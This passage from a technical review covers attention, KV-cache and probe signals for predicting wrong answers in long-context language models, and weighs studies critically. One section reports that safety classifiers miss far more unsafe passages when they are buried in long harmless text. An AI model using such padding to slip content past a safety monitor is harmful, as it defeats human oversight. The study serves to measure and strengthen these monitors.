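| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32,318 | 0.18 | 1.81 | 35% | 3% |
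| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 40,632 | 0.02 | 2.24 | 58% | 5% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 9,325 | 0.02 | 1.38 | 41% | 7% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 42,005 | 0.06 | 2.80 | 35% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,193 | 0.34 | 3.24 | 45% | 8% |

Rival statements caused most of the loss. On Qwen2.5 1.5B at 2,048 tokens, the mean loss was 0.03 with no rival, 1.37 with one, 2.24 with two and 3.45 with six or more. When Liu inserted up to five statements about other nouns, their number explained less than 0.3% of the variance. The longer trials can't separate the effects of these two kinds of competition, because every competing input of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one rival, and those of 32,768 tokens contained about 50 on average.

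Competing text reduced evidence attention from 0.51–0.77, depending on the model, to 0.17–0.31. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until evidence attention fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. The number of competing texts explained at most 4% of the variance beyond what evidence attention explained. At context lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, evidence attention still explained 32% of the variance on Qwen2.5 1.5B and 33% on Llama 3.2 3B, while context length explained 2% and 3%.

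These results also weaken one argument that length alone is harmful. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* masked the added tokens from attention and still found that performance fell. Liu repeated the masking in the retrieval task with Qwen2.5 1.5B at 32,768 tokens. Accuracy was 48 to 54% with the filler masked but 96 to 99% with it visible. Masking leaves a long gap in the position numbers, which models do not encounter in training, so it may cause errors that ordinary long text does not. Length may still matter for other tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 4,096 tokens of visible blank space lowered the same model's accuracy from 59% to 36%, although the same amount of neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%.

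Evidence attention can't serve directly as a confidence signal, because someone has to mark the evidence first. A system that already knew where the evidence was could give the model only that passage. The statistic also predicts the loss on the correct code, not whether the model's answer is right. If the probability of 4821 falls from 0.98 to 0.60, the loss rises by 0.49, but the model still answers correctly. Among inputs with no rival, evidence attention explained only 2 to 10% of the variance, so it gives little help with other kinds of error.

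Liu's evidence comes from one artificial task and models of at most 3 billion parameters. Liu also did not change the attention weights to see whether the answers changed, so the experiment doesn't prove that lost attention caused the errors.

### Attention in safety classifiers

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) did include such interventions in an experiment on safety classifiers, which label a prompt or response as safe or unsafe. It placed short passages in harmless Wikipedia text and tested 13 classifiers, two of them under both a strict and a loose rule. As the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of unsafe passages caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points, while the share of safe passages labeled correctly fell by only 1.3 points. The losses varied widely. For GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B, the share of unsafe passages caught fell only from 84% to 69%.

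As a control, the researchers filled the whole input with copies of the unsafe passage. Detection fell from 85% to 68%, compared with a fall from 76% to 25% when they padded it with Wikipedia text. Most of the decline with Wikipedia padding therefore came from the unsafe passage making up a smaller share of the input, but length also had some effect.

In the six classifiers whose internals the researchers examined, attention to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 as the input grew 128-fold. After they controlled for length, this attention still had a correlation of 0.56 with detection. That figure comes from 48 combinations of model and length, so it partly reflects differences between the six models. It doesn't show how well attention would predict errors on individual inputs.

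The interventions provide better evidence that attention affects the decision. When Chen and colleagues let the classifiers attend only to the unsafe passage, detection rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. Letting them attend only to an equal amount of random surrounding text lowered it to 24.0%. Multiplying attention to the unsafe passage by eight in selected heads raised detection by 6.4 points, while doing so in random heads made almost no difference. The small gain suggests that lost attention in the selected heads explains only part of the failure.

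Harmless text hurt these classifiers, whereas neutral filler barely affected most of Liu's models. One likely reason is that Liu's question repeats the words of the evidence, so the evidence can receive a much higher attention score than the rest of the text. A safety classifier has no question that names the unsafe passage, so many ordinary sentences may score nearly as high as that passage. A contract question that paraphrases the relevant clause may fall between these cases.

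### Lookback Lens and its successor

Other methods don't need the evidence to be marked. Lookback Lens, the starting point for much of this work, averages each head's lookback ratio over a stretch of the answer. It then applies logistic regression to these averages, 1,024 in Llama 2 7B, to predict whether the stretch contains claims that the input doesn't support.

To train it, Chuang and colleagues had Llama 2 7B write 1,000 news summaries and answer 2,655 questions from supplied documents. GPT-4o then marked the unsupported parts of each response. Llama 2 has a limit of 4,096 tokens, so this tests only short inputs. The table gives AUROC for separating supported from unsupported stretches of text, both for this method and for a classifier trained on the hidden states of layer 28.

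| Test | Lookback Lens | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Marked stretches, same task | 0.89–0.91 | 0.83–0.91 |
| Marked stretches, other task | 0.82–0.85 | 0.84–0.85 |
| Eight-token windows, same task | 0.85–0.87 | 0.95–0.97 |
| Eight-token windows, other task | 0.66 | 0.58–0.59 |

Testing on windows is more realistic because nobody marks the doubtful parts of a new answer in advance. In that test, Lookback Lens did worse than hidden states on the task it was trained on and better on the other task, though its score of 0.66 on the other task is modest. A gate also needs one score for the whole answer, and this test did not measure how well the method provides one.

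Transfer to other models is even harder, because heads with similar functions can be in different positions in each model. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B both generated the claim that a restaurant closed on Mondays was open from Monday to Sunday. For the word "Sunday", the lookback ratios of corresponding heads in the two models had a correlation of 0.04. Across 104 such words, the correlation never exceeded 0.19.

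LEMON is a graph neural network, a model that works on points and the links between them. The points are stretches of the answer, plus one for the whole input, and the links carry attention weights from every layer and head. LEMON also uses the token probabilities. The order of the heads does not affect its output, so it can monitor a model that was not in its training data. Training still requires answers from other models with their unsupported parts marked.

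Bar-Shalom and colleagues used six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, training LEMON on five and testing it on the sixth, with each model held out in turn. The tasks, from the RAGTruth benchmark, were describing businesses from structured records, answering questions from passages and summarizing text. Average AUROC was 0.69 for the better version of LEMON, 0.60 for token probability, 0.52 for Lookback Lens and 0.51 for a hidden-state classifier. Lookback Lens transferred better from Llama 2 7B to 13B in its developers' tests, but they first fitted a mapping between the two models' attention heads.

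LEMON's lead over token probability comes partly from training. The trained network still reached an AUROC of 0.65 using only token probabilities, and it reached 0.66 using only attention. Combining the two did better than either alone, but adding attention to the probabilities raised AUROC by only about 0.05.

LEMON can also stop an answer partway through when an unsupported claim becomes likely. In the test of this feature, coverage was the share of generated text that the system returned, and selective risk was the share of returned text that was unsupported. LEMON's AURC averaged 0.089, against 0.123 for token probability, and was lower in 17 of 18 model-task combinations.

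These results don't cover long inputs, where two of LEMON's preprocessing steps could cause problems. LEMON discards attention weights below 0.1, but in a long input, weights that small can add up to a large share of the attention. It also merges all input tokens into one point, so it can't distinguish attention to 4821 from attention to 7350.

The Fatigue Index, from *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (Marwah, Garimella and colleagues, 2026), needs no labeled answers. It combines falling attention to the start of the prompt, unusual output entropy and drift in the hidden state, with fixed weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Across nine models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, it predicted declining task performance with an AUROC of 0.95. But it was designed for long outputs that become repetitive or stop following instructions. In the test of input length, attention to the prompt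 was already near zero throughout at 1,446 tokens, so that part of the score can do little to distinguish good answers from bad ones on longer inputs.

### Attention between answer tokens

RAUQ (recurrent attention-based uncertainty quantification) uses the attention weight from each answer token to the answer token just before it, and does not use attention to the input. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* shows Llama 3.1 8B answering a question about what King Henry holds in a portrait. One head attends strongly to the preceding token throughout the answer, except at the wrong word, "falcon", where the weight drops sharply.

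The method has four steps:

1. In each of the middle layers, it picks the head with the highest average attention to the preceding answer token.
2. It sets the confidence of the first token to its probability, $c_1 = p_1$.
3. For each later token, it combines the token's probability with the confidence carried over from the one before:

$$c_t = \alpha p_t + (1-\alpha)\,a_{t,t-1}\,c_{t-1}$$

4. It averages $-\ln c_t$ over the $L$ tokens of the answer and takes the highest average among the layers as the uncertainty score.

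The earlier probabilities for "48", "2" and "1" were 0.60, 0.90 and 0.95. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and attention weights to the preceding token of 0.8 and 0.7, the confidences are 0.60, 0.56 and 0.51, and the uncertainty is 0.59. If the last weight drops to 0.1, the last confidence falls to 0.24 and the uncertainty rises to 0.84, even though the token probabilities are the same.

RAUQ needs no labeled answers beyond a small set that its developers used to choose $\alpha$. They tested it on models with 360 million to 70 billion parameters, using twelve datasets of questions, summaries and translations. None of the datasets was a long-context test. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average PRR over the first half of the rejection curve was 0.413, compared with 0.330 when attention was removed from the formula. Attention didn't help on CoQA, where PRR was 0.265 with it and 0.267 without it. CoQA is the task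 most like answering from a document, since its answers come from a passage. For models trained to follow instructions, the developers set $\alpha$ to 0.9 and replaced the probability with a score computed from entropy, which leaves attention a small role.

*The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) tested RAUQ on passages that contradict themselves and therefore support no single answer. For Qwen2.5 7B, RAUQ's AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.50 for perplexity and 0.47 for semantic entropy. A variant that replaced attention to the preceding token with average attention to the input reached 0.72. Both versions seem to detect conflicting statements when output confidence can't.

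There is another possible explanation for the variant's result. Attention weights add up to one, so their average over $m$ input tokens can't exceed $1/m$. With a passage of 300 tokens, the attention term almost disappears. If the calculation starts from $c_1 = p_1$, as in RAUQ, the score becomes roughly

$$u \approx -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\ln p_t + \left(1-\frac{1}{L}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

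The first part ranks answers exactly as perplexity does, and the second depends only on answer length. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the second part adds 1.15 to the uncertainty of a two-token answer and 2.07 to that of a ten-token answer. Some of the gain over perplexity may therefore come from answer length, which was not among the baselines. Hajji and colleagues also chose $\alpha$ to maximize AUROC on benchmarks that included these passages. With all their datasets pooled, RAUQ and perplexity both scored 0.78 for the same model.

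### Weighting token probabilities by attention

Attention can also indicate which words of an answer matter. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024), in *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood*, run self-verification but ignore the model's reply. They weight each answer token by the attention it gets from the last token of the self-verification prompt:

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{L} w_t \ln p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{a_t}{\sum_{i=1}^{L} a_i}$$

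For "The code is 4821", the predictable first three words raised the mean log-probability from −0.22 for the code alone to −0.12. If each of the code's three tokens gets 30% of the weight and the other words share the remaining 10%, the score is −0.20, close to the code's own score.

The method needs about 1,000 labeled questions to find the ten heads whose weights work best. Lin and colleagues tested it on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, both without documents, and on CoQA. The table shows AUROC for the mean log-probability before the arrow and for the weighted version after it.

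| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.879 → 0.897 | 0.695 → 0.737 | 0.726 → 0.733 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.881 → 0.897 | 0.758 → 0.780 | 0.720 → 0.733 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.886 → 0.908 | 0.711 → 0.767 | 0.706 → 0.718 |

The gains were again smallest on CoQA. Weighting corrects for unimportant words but, like INTRYGUE, it doesn't help when the model confidently copies a false answer.

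*Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (Li, Qiang et al., 2025) extends the idea to answers that follow a chain of reasoning. The method starts from the answer tokens, finds the earlier tokens with the highest attention weights, and repeats the search from those tokens until it reaches the input. It keeps at most ten reasoning tokens and estimates the probability of the answer while allowing for alternatives to them. To avoid using labeled data, it picks the heads with the lowest attention entropy at each step, so it can still select a head whose attention is concentrated on irrelevant text. Li and colleagues report better calibration than other methods on mathematics and logic problems with models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, but better calibration doesn't guarantee a better ranking of answers by confidence.

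### The cost of reading attention weights

Fast attention code normally doesn't return the attention weights. It processes the input in blocks and keeps only the weighted sum of the values, because the full table of weights grows with the square of the input length. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, and for an input of 131,072 tokens, each head has about 17 billion pairs of positions. Storing a 16-bit weight for every pair in every head would take 35 terabytes.

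Most of these signals need far less memory. The weights from a single token, such as the last token of the question, take up about 270 megabytes across all heads and 2 megabytes for eight heads. The software can compute them separately, using that token's query and the stored keys. Liu needed only the final question token's weights in eight heads, and used PyTorch's fast attention function with an ordinary workstation and laptop graphics card. Signals that follow the whole answer require this computation for every new token. Testing an answer by switching heads off also requires additional runs.

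LEMON's developers had to replace the fast attention code with a slower version that returns the attention weights. Monitoring added 6 to 8% to the time per token for Llama 2 13B on one short example, mostly from extracting attention and updating the graph. RAUQ's developers measured an overhead of only 0.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, while methods that sample several answers added more than 400%. Neither measurement used a long input, where switching to slower attention code would add much more time than it does on a news article.

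## Measures taken from the key-value cache

Attention weights exist only briefly, but keys and values stay in memory until the answer is complete, so a system can read a signal from the cache without switching to slower attention code. The signal might predict that a model with a full cache will answer wrongly, or that compressing the cache will cause an error the model would otherwise have avoided. Almost all the published evidence concerns compression.

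### What can be computed from a cache

In each attention head, the key $k_i$ and value $v_i$ of token $i$ are lists of $d$ numbers. The simplest measure is the norm, or length, of a vector:

$$\|k_i\| = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{c=1}^{d} k_{i,c}^2}$$

Some compression methods use it to choose which tokens to keep.

Other measures describe how varied the vectors are. Stack the keys as the rows of a matrix $K$ with singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_m$. The effective rank is

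$$\mathrm{erank}(K) = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i} p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

It is 1 if all the keys point in the same direction, and equals the number of keys if they are perpendicular and equally long. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) uses it to detect made-up answers, but computes it from embedding vectors instead of the cache. A related measure, which also grows with the norms, is the log-determinant capacity:

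$$\mathrm{capacity}(K) = \ln\det(I + KK^{\top}) = \sum_i \ln(1 + \sigma_i^2)$$

Two perpendicular keys of length 3 have a capacity of 4.6, and two identical ones 2.9.

The last two measures apply only to compressed caches. If $E$ is the set of evidence tokens and $R$ the set of tokens still in the cache, the share of evidence retained is $|R \cap E| / |E|$. A cache that keeps "48" and "1" but drops "2" retains two thirds of the river's code. If the software instead rounds each key $k_i$ to $\hat{k}_i$, the attention score for a query $q$ changes by

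$$\varepsilon_i = \frac{q \cdot (\hat{k}_i - k_i)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Only the part of the rounding error that lies along the query changes the score, so the same rounding can be harmless for one query and harmful for another.

### Predicting wrong answers from a full cache

There is very little evidence on whether any measure of a full cache predicts wrong answers, and it comes from short problems. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Speedup*, tested a method called KV-CoE on mathematics and theorem questions. It averages each token's cached values over all layers to get one vector per token, then measures how much that vector changes from one token to the next. The first version, KV-CoE-R, is a weighted sum of two averages:

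$$\alpha\,\bar{\delta} + \beta\,\bar{\theta}$$

Here $\bar{\delta}$ is the average distance between the vectors of neighboring tokens, $\bar{\theta}$ is the average angle between them, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. A second version, KV-CoE-C, combines the distances and angles as complex numbers. The table shows AUROC.

| Model and test | Maximum probability | Entropy | KV-CoE-R | KV-CoE-C |
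|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TheoremQA | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2 7B, MATH | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2 7B, TheoremQA | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

With Qwen2, maximum probability had an AUROC of 0.05, which means that the wrong answer had the higher confidence in 95% of pairs of right and wrong answers. Reversing that ranking would give 0.95, and doing the same on MATH would give 0.88, both better than either cache score. A reversal this strong may come from something peculiar in the answers, such as wrong ones that repeat predictable text. The only clear gain from the cache scores is therefore for Llama on TheoremQA. Whether norms, effective rank or capacity can identify wrong answers to questions about long documents is still open.

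### How compression turns correct answers wrong

Dropping cache entries does much less damage when the method has already seen the question. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Error Certificates for KV-Cache Eviction via Randomized Design*, tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on documents of 6,000 and 16,000 tokens. At 16,000 tokens, a method that knew the question and kept a quarter of the cache lost 6.2% of the answers that the full cache got right. Methods that dropped entries before seeing the question lost 40 to 58%. The gap persisted at every length from 6,000 to 125,000 tokens in artificial retrieval tests, where dropping entries before the question lost 70 to 100% of correct answers and dropping them afterwards lost almost none.

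*KVDiagnosis* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2027) compared eight compression methods with the full cache, using Qwen3-8B on 2,600 questions. The lightest setting usually kept 75% of the cache entries or stored them in 8 bits, and the heaviest kept 25% or used 2 bits. An answer counted as lost if it was right with the full cache and wrong with the compressed one. Across all methods and settings, compression lost 12,520 of 48,898 correct answers, or 26%.

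| Test | Input | Correct answers lost, lightest setting | Correct answers lost, heaviest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 8,000 tokens | 8% | 46% |
| RULER | 16,000 tokens | 7% | 42% |
| Qasper | one research paper | 10% | 36% |
| HotpotQA | several documents | 9% | 40% |

Average scores don't show all of these losses, partly because compression also corrects some wrong answers. At the lightest compression setting, four methods scored within 0.3 points of the full cache but failed on 0.8 to 2.0% of the questions that the full cache answered correctly.

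Methods with similar average scores fail on different questions. SnapKV keeps the tokens that get the most attention from the last part of the prompt, while TOVA uses attention from the latest token. They averaged 84.8 and 85.7, but in 11 of 12 combinations of test and setting, both methods failed at most 38.5% of the questions that at least one failed. At that limit, if each method failed 100 questions, they would have at most about 56 of them in common.

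Each method's failures depend on what it discards. StreamingLLM keeps only the first few tokens and the most recent ones, so it mostly fails to retrieve facts from the middle of the input. ChunkKV keeps or drops whole passages, and often fails when the model has to pick one of several keys or follow a chain of references. Rounding affects every token, and its failures are spread more evenly across tasks. A gate tuned to detect one method's failures may therefore miss another's.

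To find out what went wrong, Qiu and colleagues averaged the share of evidence retained over all combinations of layer and head, $U$:

$$\mathrm{ERR} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U}\frac{|R_u \cap E|}{|E|}$$

A companion measure, evidence coverage, counts a passage as present in a head if at least half its tokens survive there. In 63% of the lost answers, average coverage was below 90%, and in 40% it was below half. Evidence attention retention, or EAR, measures whether the model still uses the evidence that remains:

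$$\mathrm{EAR} = \frac{\text{evidence attention mass with the compressed cache}}{\text{evidence attention mass with the full cache}}$$

The drop in EAR separated lost answers from those that survived compression with an AUROC of 0.82, against 0.75 for the drop in ERR. An experiment supports a causal role for attention in some cases. In 96 failures with low EAR and no measured loss of evidence, the researchers multiplied the attention weights on the evidence by four before normalization. This restored 28 answers, while boosting an equal number of other tokens restored only 6. However, only 104 of the 12,520 failures fell into this category alone.

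Qiu and colleagues designed these measures for diagnosis. ERR and EAR both require someone to mark the evidence. EAR also requires a run with the full cache, and a system that had already made that run could return the answer from it.

### Predicting the damage before compressing

A warning is more useful to an operator if it arrives before compression. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *RAVEL-KV*, tried to predict which requests would get worse results after compression. They gave Mistral 7B 1,331 requests of 1,500 to 16,000 tokens and compressed the cache with four methods at five budgets of 256 to 4,096 tokens. In 16% of the compressed runs, the score fell by more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier predicted these large losses with an AUROC of 0.872, and no request appeared in both its training and test data.

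The classifier's inputs were the task, the compression method, the budget, the prompt's length and simple features of the text, such as the share of digits. None were measured from the cache. Much of its success probably came from the method and budget. With 4,096 tokens kept, SnapKV caused a large loss in 1.1% of runs, while L2Norm, which ranks tokens by the norms of their keys, did so in 18.0%. With 256 tokens kept, the figures were 16.3% and 59.1%. On the smallest and largest budgets alone, a predictor that gave every request the average rate of large losses for its method and budget would reach an AUROC of about 0.81. Pooling runs across compression settings can therefore inflate the AUROC, as pooling across input lengths can.

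There is still much room to improve the choice of setting. When Rehman and Shafique chose a setting for each request in hindsight, they could remove 94% of the tokens on average without ever causing a large loss. When they used predicted quality to choose, they removed about as many tokens but caused a large loss in 15.8% of cases.

Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *PAGE*, instead compute a statistic for each input. It is based on attention as the model reads the prompt, so it isn't strictly a cache measure. For each layer, they find the 32 tokens that each head attends to most when the model processes the end of the prompt, and measure how much these sets overlap between heads. The statistic is the average overlap in the first third of the layers minus the average in the last third. PAGE drops cache entries when this difference is large and keeps the full cache when it is small.

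The statistic distinguished safe from unsafe compression perfectly on the data used to choose the threshold. Its AUROC was 0.978, 0.899 and 0.741 on three other combinations of model and input length. The inputs had 4,000 or 16,000 tokens. With Mistral 7B at 4,000 tokens, SnapKV's accuracy on a difficult retrieval task fell from 99% to 0% at the smallest budget, while PAGE kept it at 89%. But most of the benefit came from that task. Over all models and compression methods, PAGE raised accuracy by 22.9 percentage points with the task included and 4.5 without it. Its threshold also failed on some other model families, and setting a new one for them required about 100 unlabeled inputs.

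### Retained capacity and the compression ratio

Capacity can be measured without knowing where the evidence is. In *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction via a Unified Information-Theoretic Objective*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) computed it for the keys left in the cache, the values' contribution to the output, and the two together. They ran Qwen3-8B with six compression methods, removing 25, 50, 75 or 90% of the cache entries. On Qasper, the Spearman correlation between retained capacity and task score was 0.75 to 0.85, depending on the capacity measure.

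These correlations pool the four compression ratios. Removing an entry can never raise the capacity of the entries that remain, and removing more entries also tends to lower the score, so compression alone can make capacity and score correlate. If every method had a higher capacity and score at one ratio than any method had at the next, harsher one, the correlation across the 24 points would average 0.94 even if capacity and score were unrelated within each ratio.

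The real scores overlap more than that. CapKV, the researchers' own method, scored 37.7 on Qasper with 75% of the entries removed, while Knorm, which ranks tokens by norm, scored 24.0 with 50% removed. Pooling alone would therefore produce a correlation below 0.94, but it could still account for much of the reported 0.75 to 0.85. Yang, Tang and colleagues say that the better methods retain more capacity, but that KeyDiff, which favors keys that differ from each other, retains relatively high key capacity without a matching gain in score. Without a correlation for each ratio, the pooled figures can't establish that capacity predicts the score at a fixed ratio.

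Using such a measure to decide which answers to withhold would require still more evidence, because each of the 24 points is an average over a whole dataset. The measure could rank compression methods perfectly and still not separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Estimating the error at run time

After a method drops entries from the cache, the remaining entries may not be enough to tell how much harm it did. Xie and Alanwar prove this for methods that always keep the highest-scoring tokens and ignore the values when scoring them. If the values of the dropped tokens change, such a method still keeps exactly the same entries, so anything computed from them is unchanged, but the full cache's output can change by any amount. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, shuffling the dropped values raised the true error from 0.014 to 0.898 without altering any statistic of the retained cache.

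In one example, Qwen2.5 7B read a 30-turn conversation in which the user gave a wifi password. With 15% of the cache left, the model made up a different password with 97.7% confidence.

Xie and Alanwar's solution borrows from survey sampling. The system always keeps the most important tokens, and keeps each of the others at random with a known probability $\pi_i$. A token kept with a probability of 0.1 then stands for ten, so its attention weight counts ten times. The spread among the sampled tokens gives an estimate of the error:

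$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{\hat{N}^2}\sum_{i}\frac{1-\pi_i}{\pi_i^2}\,a_i^2\,\|v_i-\hat{y}\|^2, \qquad \hat{N} = \sum_{i \in R}\frac{a_i}{\pi_i}$$

The first sum covers the randomly kept tokens, $a_i$ is the exponential of a token's attention score, and $\hat{y}$ is the head's estimated output. The system uses $\hat{V}$ to compute an error bound, which held in about 97% of 12,096 checks on Qwen2.5 1.5B.

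On artificial retrieval tasks with four models, this bound predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.84. Answering only the 30% of questions with the lowest bounds reduced the error rate from 57.5% to 22.9%. On real documents of 6,000 and 16,000 tokens, its AUROC was 0.56 to 0.57, and output log-probability did better. Most errors on these documents would also have occurred with the full cache, and an estimate of compression error can't detect those. The bound was better at distinguishing them from errors caused by compression, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.75, which helps a system decide when to run the model again with the full cache.

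Rounding leaves an approximate copy of every key, so its error is easier to bound. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WitCert*, split each key into $B$ bands of coordinates and store the size of the rounding error in each, $w_{i,b}$. When a query arrives, the change in a token's attention score can't exceed

$$c_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\|q_b\|\,w_{i,b}$$

If $\tilde{p}_i$ is the attention weight with the rounded cache, the share of attention that rounding moves from some tokens to others is at most

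$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(A^2 - 1\right), \qquad A = \sum_i \tilde{p}_i\, e^{c_i}$$

At most 5% of the attention moves when $c_i = 0.05$ for every token, and at most 25% when $c_i = 0.2$. This version works with any rounding method but is very loose at low precision. A tighter version requires an 8-bit method that adds a known random offset before rounding. Its guarantee has a small chance of failure and assumes that queries don't depend on the rounding errors, which isn't true in ordinary text generation. Wei and colleagues found that the error never exceeded the bound in 1,000 generated answers.

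A step is certified if the bound on moved attention is at most 0.2 and the error in the values is small. Wei and colleagues call the share of certified steps "coverage", which is different from the share of questions a system answers. The table shows the share of certified steps for the tighter version, with a range where the two kinds of text gave different results.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
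|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 64–65% | 57–60% | 27–41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72–77% | 74–77% | 71–77% |

Qwen2.5 1.5B was built for 32,000 tokens and needed an extension method called YaRN to reach 128,000, whereas Llama 3.1 8B accepts 128,000 without one. Wei and colleagues attribute the decline to the way YaRN changes attention. The Llama results show that length alone need not reduce the share, but the models also differ in size and family, so the comparison can't isolate YaRN's effect.

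A certificate guarantees that attention is close to what it would have been with exact keys, so a certified step may still copy the rival code 7350 if the exact cache would have led the model to copy it. A missing certificate does not mean that the answer is wrong, either. Compressing any one of the 28 layers alone caused no loss, because damage builds up across layers. The bound is therefore more useful for deciding where to restore exact entries than for judging answers. On hard RULER tasks, restoring exact entries where the bound was highest raised the score of one 8-bit cache from 22.8 to 79.7, within a point of the uncompressed score.

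### Output confidence as a guide to cache size

Output confidence can also control compression. Li and Miao (2026), in *CONF-KV*, compute a score each time the model produces a token:

$$c = 0.4\,(1-\hat{H}) + 0.3\,\sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{p^{(1)}}{p^{(2)}}\right) + 0.3\,p^{(1)}$$

Here $\hat{H}$ is the entropy divided by its maximum, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $p^{(1)}$ and $p^{(2)}$ are the two highest token probabilities. In the retrieval test, the cache kept 256 tokens when $c$ was at least 0.7 and 512 otherwise. On inputs of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, gpt-oss-20b found the planted sentence in 91.4% of cases with this cache. It found the sentence in 53.8% of cases with a cache that always kept the latest 512 tokens, and in 80.6% with H2O, which keeps the tokens that have received the most attention.

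Most of the remaining failures occurred when the model was confident just before it had to look up a rare name. The formula can give a high confidence score even when the model is uncertain. In the earlier example, the first token of the river's code had a probability of 0.60 and its rival 0.30. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, $c$ is 0.75, so the cache would shrink. Raising the threshold to 0.8 fixed most of these failures but used 12% more memory. A larger budget can't restore a token that the system has already dropped.

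The method assumes that a less confident model needs more context. Li and Miao tested this by removing the latest 256 tokens and measuring how much the predictions changed. For GPT-2, the correlation between this change and confidence was −0.77, and they report the same effect in three larger models. Because the test removed only recent text, it doesn't show whether a less confident model needs evidence from much earlier in the input.

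*ActKV* (2026) proposes a similar use of confidence for AI agents. It took 100 runs that had succeeded with the full cache and cut the cache to between 30% and 5% of its size. Smaller caches lowered both the success rate and the model's confidence. Low confidence could plausibly warn that the cache is too small, but a trend across cache sizes doesn't show that confidence can identify which runs will fail at any one size.

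### Training a model to abstain after compression

In *Compression-Aware Abstention*, Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari (2026) trained a model to decline when compression had removed the evidence. One of their questions is who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*. The answer is Mike Medavoy, but when that name was missing from the context, Qwen2.5 7B answered "Kevin Smith".

The label for each training example depended on how much of each answer-bearing phrase remained in the cache. The model had to answer if at least 80% of every phrase remained, and decline if less than 30% of any phrase did. Cases in between were discarded. The phrases had a median length of three tokens. Labels based on whole paragraphs didn't work, because a cache that keeps half its tokens keeps about half of almost every paragraph, whether or not the answer survives.

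After training on about 2,600 examples, the model gave confident wrong answers to 7 of the 366 questions with missing evidence, down from 232. It answered correctly or declined appropriately in 86% of all 463 test cases, up from 32%.

A rule that ignored the text scored 93% by declining to answer whenever less than 80% of the cache remained. The evidence was usually missing from small caches and present in large ones, so the retention ratio alone predicted most of the labels. However, the 93% overstates the rule's performance because it counts every decision to answer as a correct answer. If the rule had returned the untrained model's answers, it would have scored about 86%, the same as the trained model. Under either scoring method, the trained model's overall score can't show that it learned to check for evidence.

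Results at a single retention ratio are more informative. With half the tokens left, where the two labels were about equally common, two trained versions handled 65% and 69% of 48 cases correctly, against 54% for the best fixed decision. With 80% left, only seven questions had lost their evidence, and one version gave confident wrong answers to the same four of them in all three training runs. Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari suggest that the model relies on the retention ratio and deletion patterns, and often does not check whether the particular evidence it needs is there.

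Seven questions are too few to be conclusive, and other tests show that the model does respond to content. For 22 questions, the researchers compared two contexts of equal length: the half of the tokens that the compression method rated most useful, and the other half. The model answered when given the first and declined all 22 questions when given the second. It may have declined only because the second half looked more garbled, but it also declined much more often when the researchers replaced only the answer's tokens with other tokens. The model therefore seems to use both the evidence and cruder cues.

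In these tests, the model read the surviving tokens as ordinary text. When the untrained model instead worked from an actual compressed cache with 80% of the tokens left, it correctly answered 1 of the 69 questions whose evidence had survived. A version trained on compressed caches correctly answered 22. At that ratio, the main problem became using evidence that was still in the cache, rather than recognizing that evidence was missing.

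## Hidden-state probes, and what internal signals add to output confidence

A model computes each token's probabilities from a single hidden state, the one after the last layer. Other hidden states may contain information about errors that never reaches the output. Researchers look for it with probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. Many studies report that a probe ranks answers better than output confidence does, but far fewer test whether adding a probe helps a system that already has output confidence.

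### Training and testing a correctness probe

Training a probe to predict correctness takes four steps:

1. Run the model on questions with known answers and record the hidden state $h$ at one layer and one token, such as the last token of the question.
2. Grade each answer as right or wrong.
3. Fit a classifier on some of the questions. Most probes use logistic regression, which learns a weight for every number in $h$:

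$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

4. Choose the layer on a second set of questions and measure AUROC on a third.

If the model answers each question several times, all its answers to one question must go in the same set. Otherwise the probe can do well just by recognizing questions from its training data.

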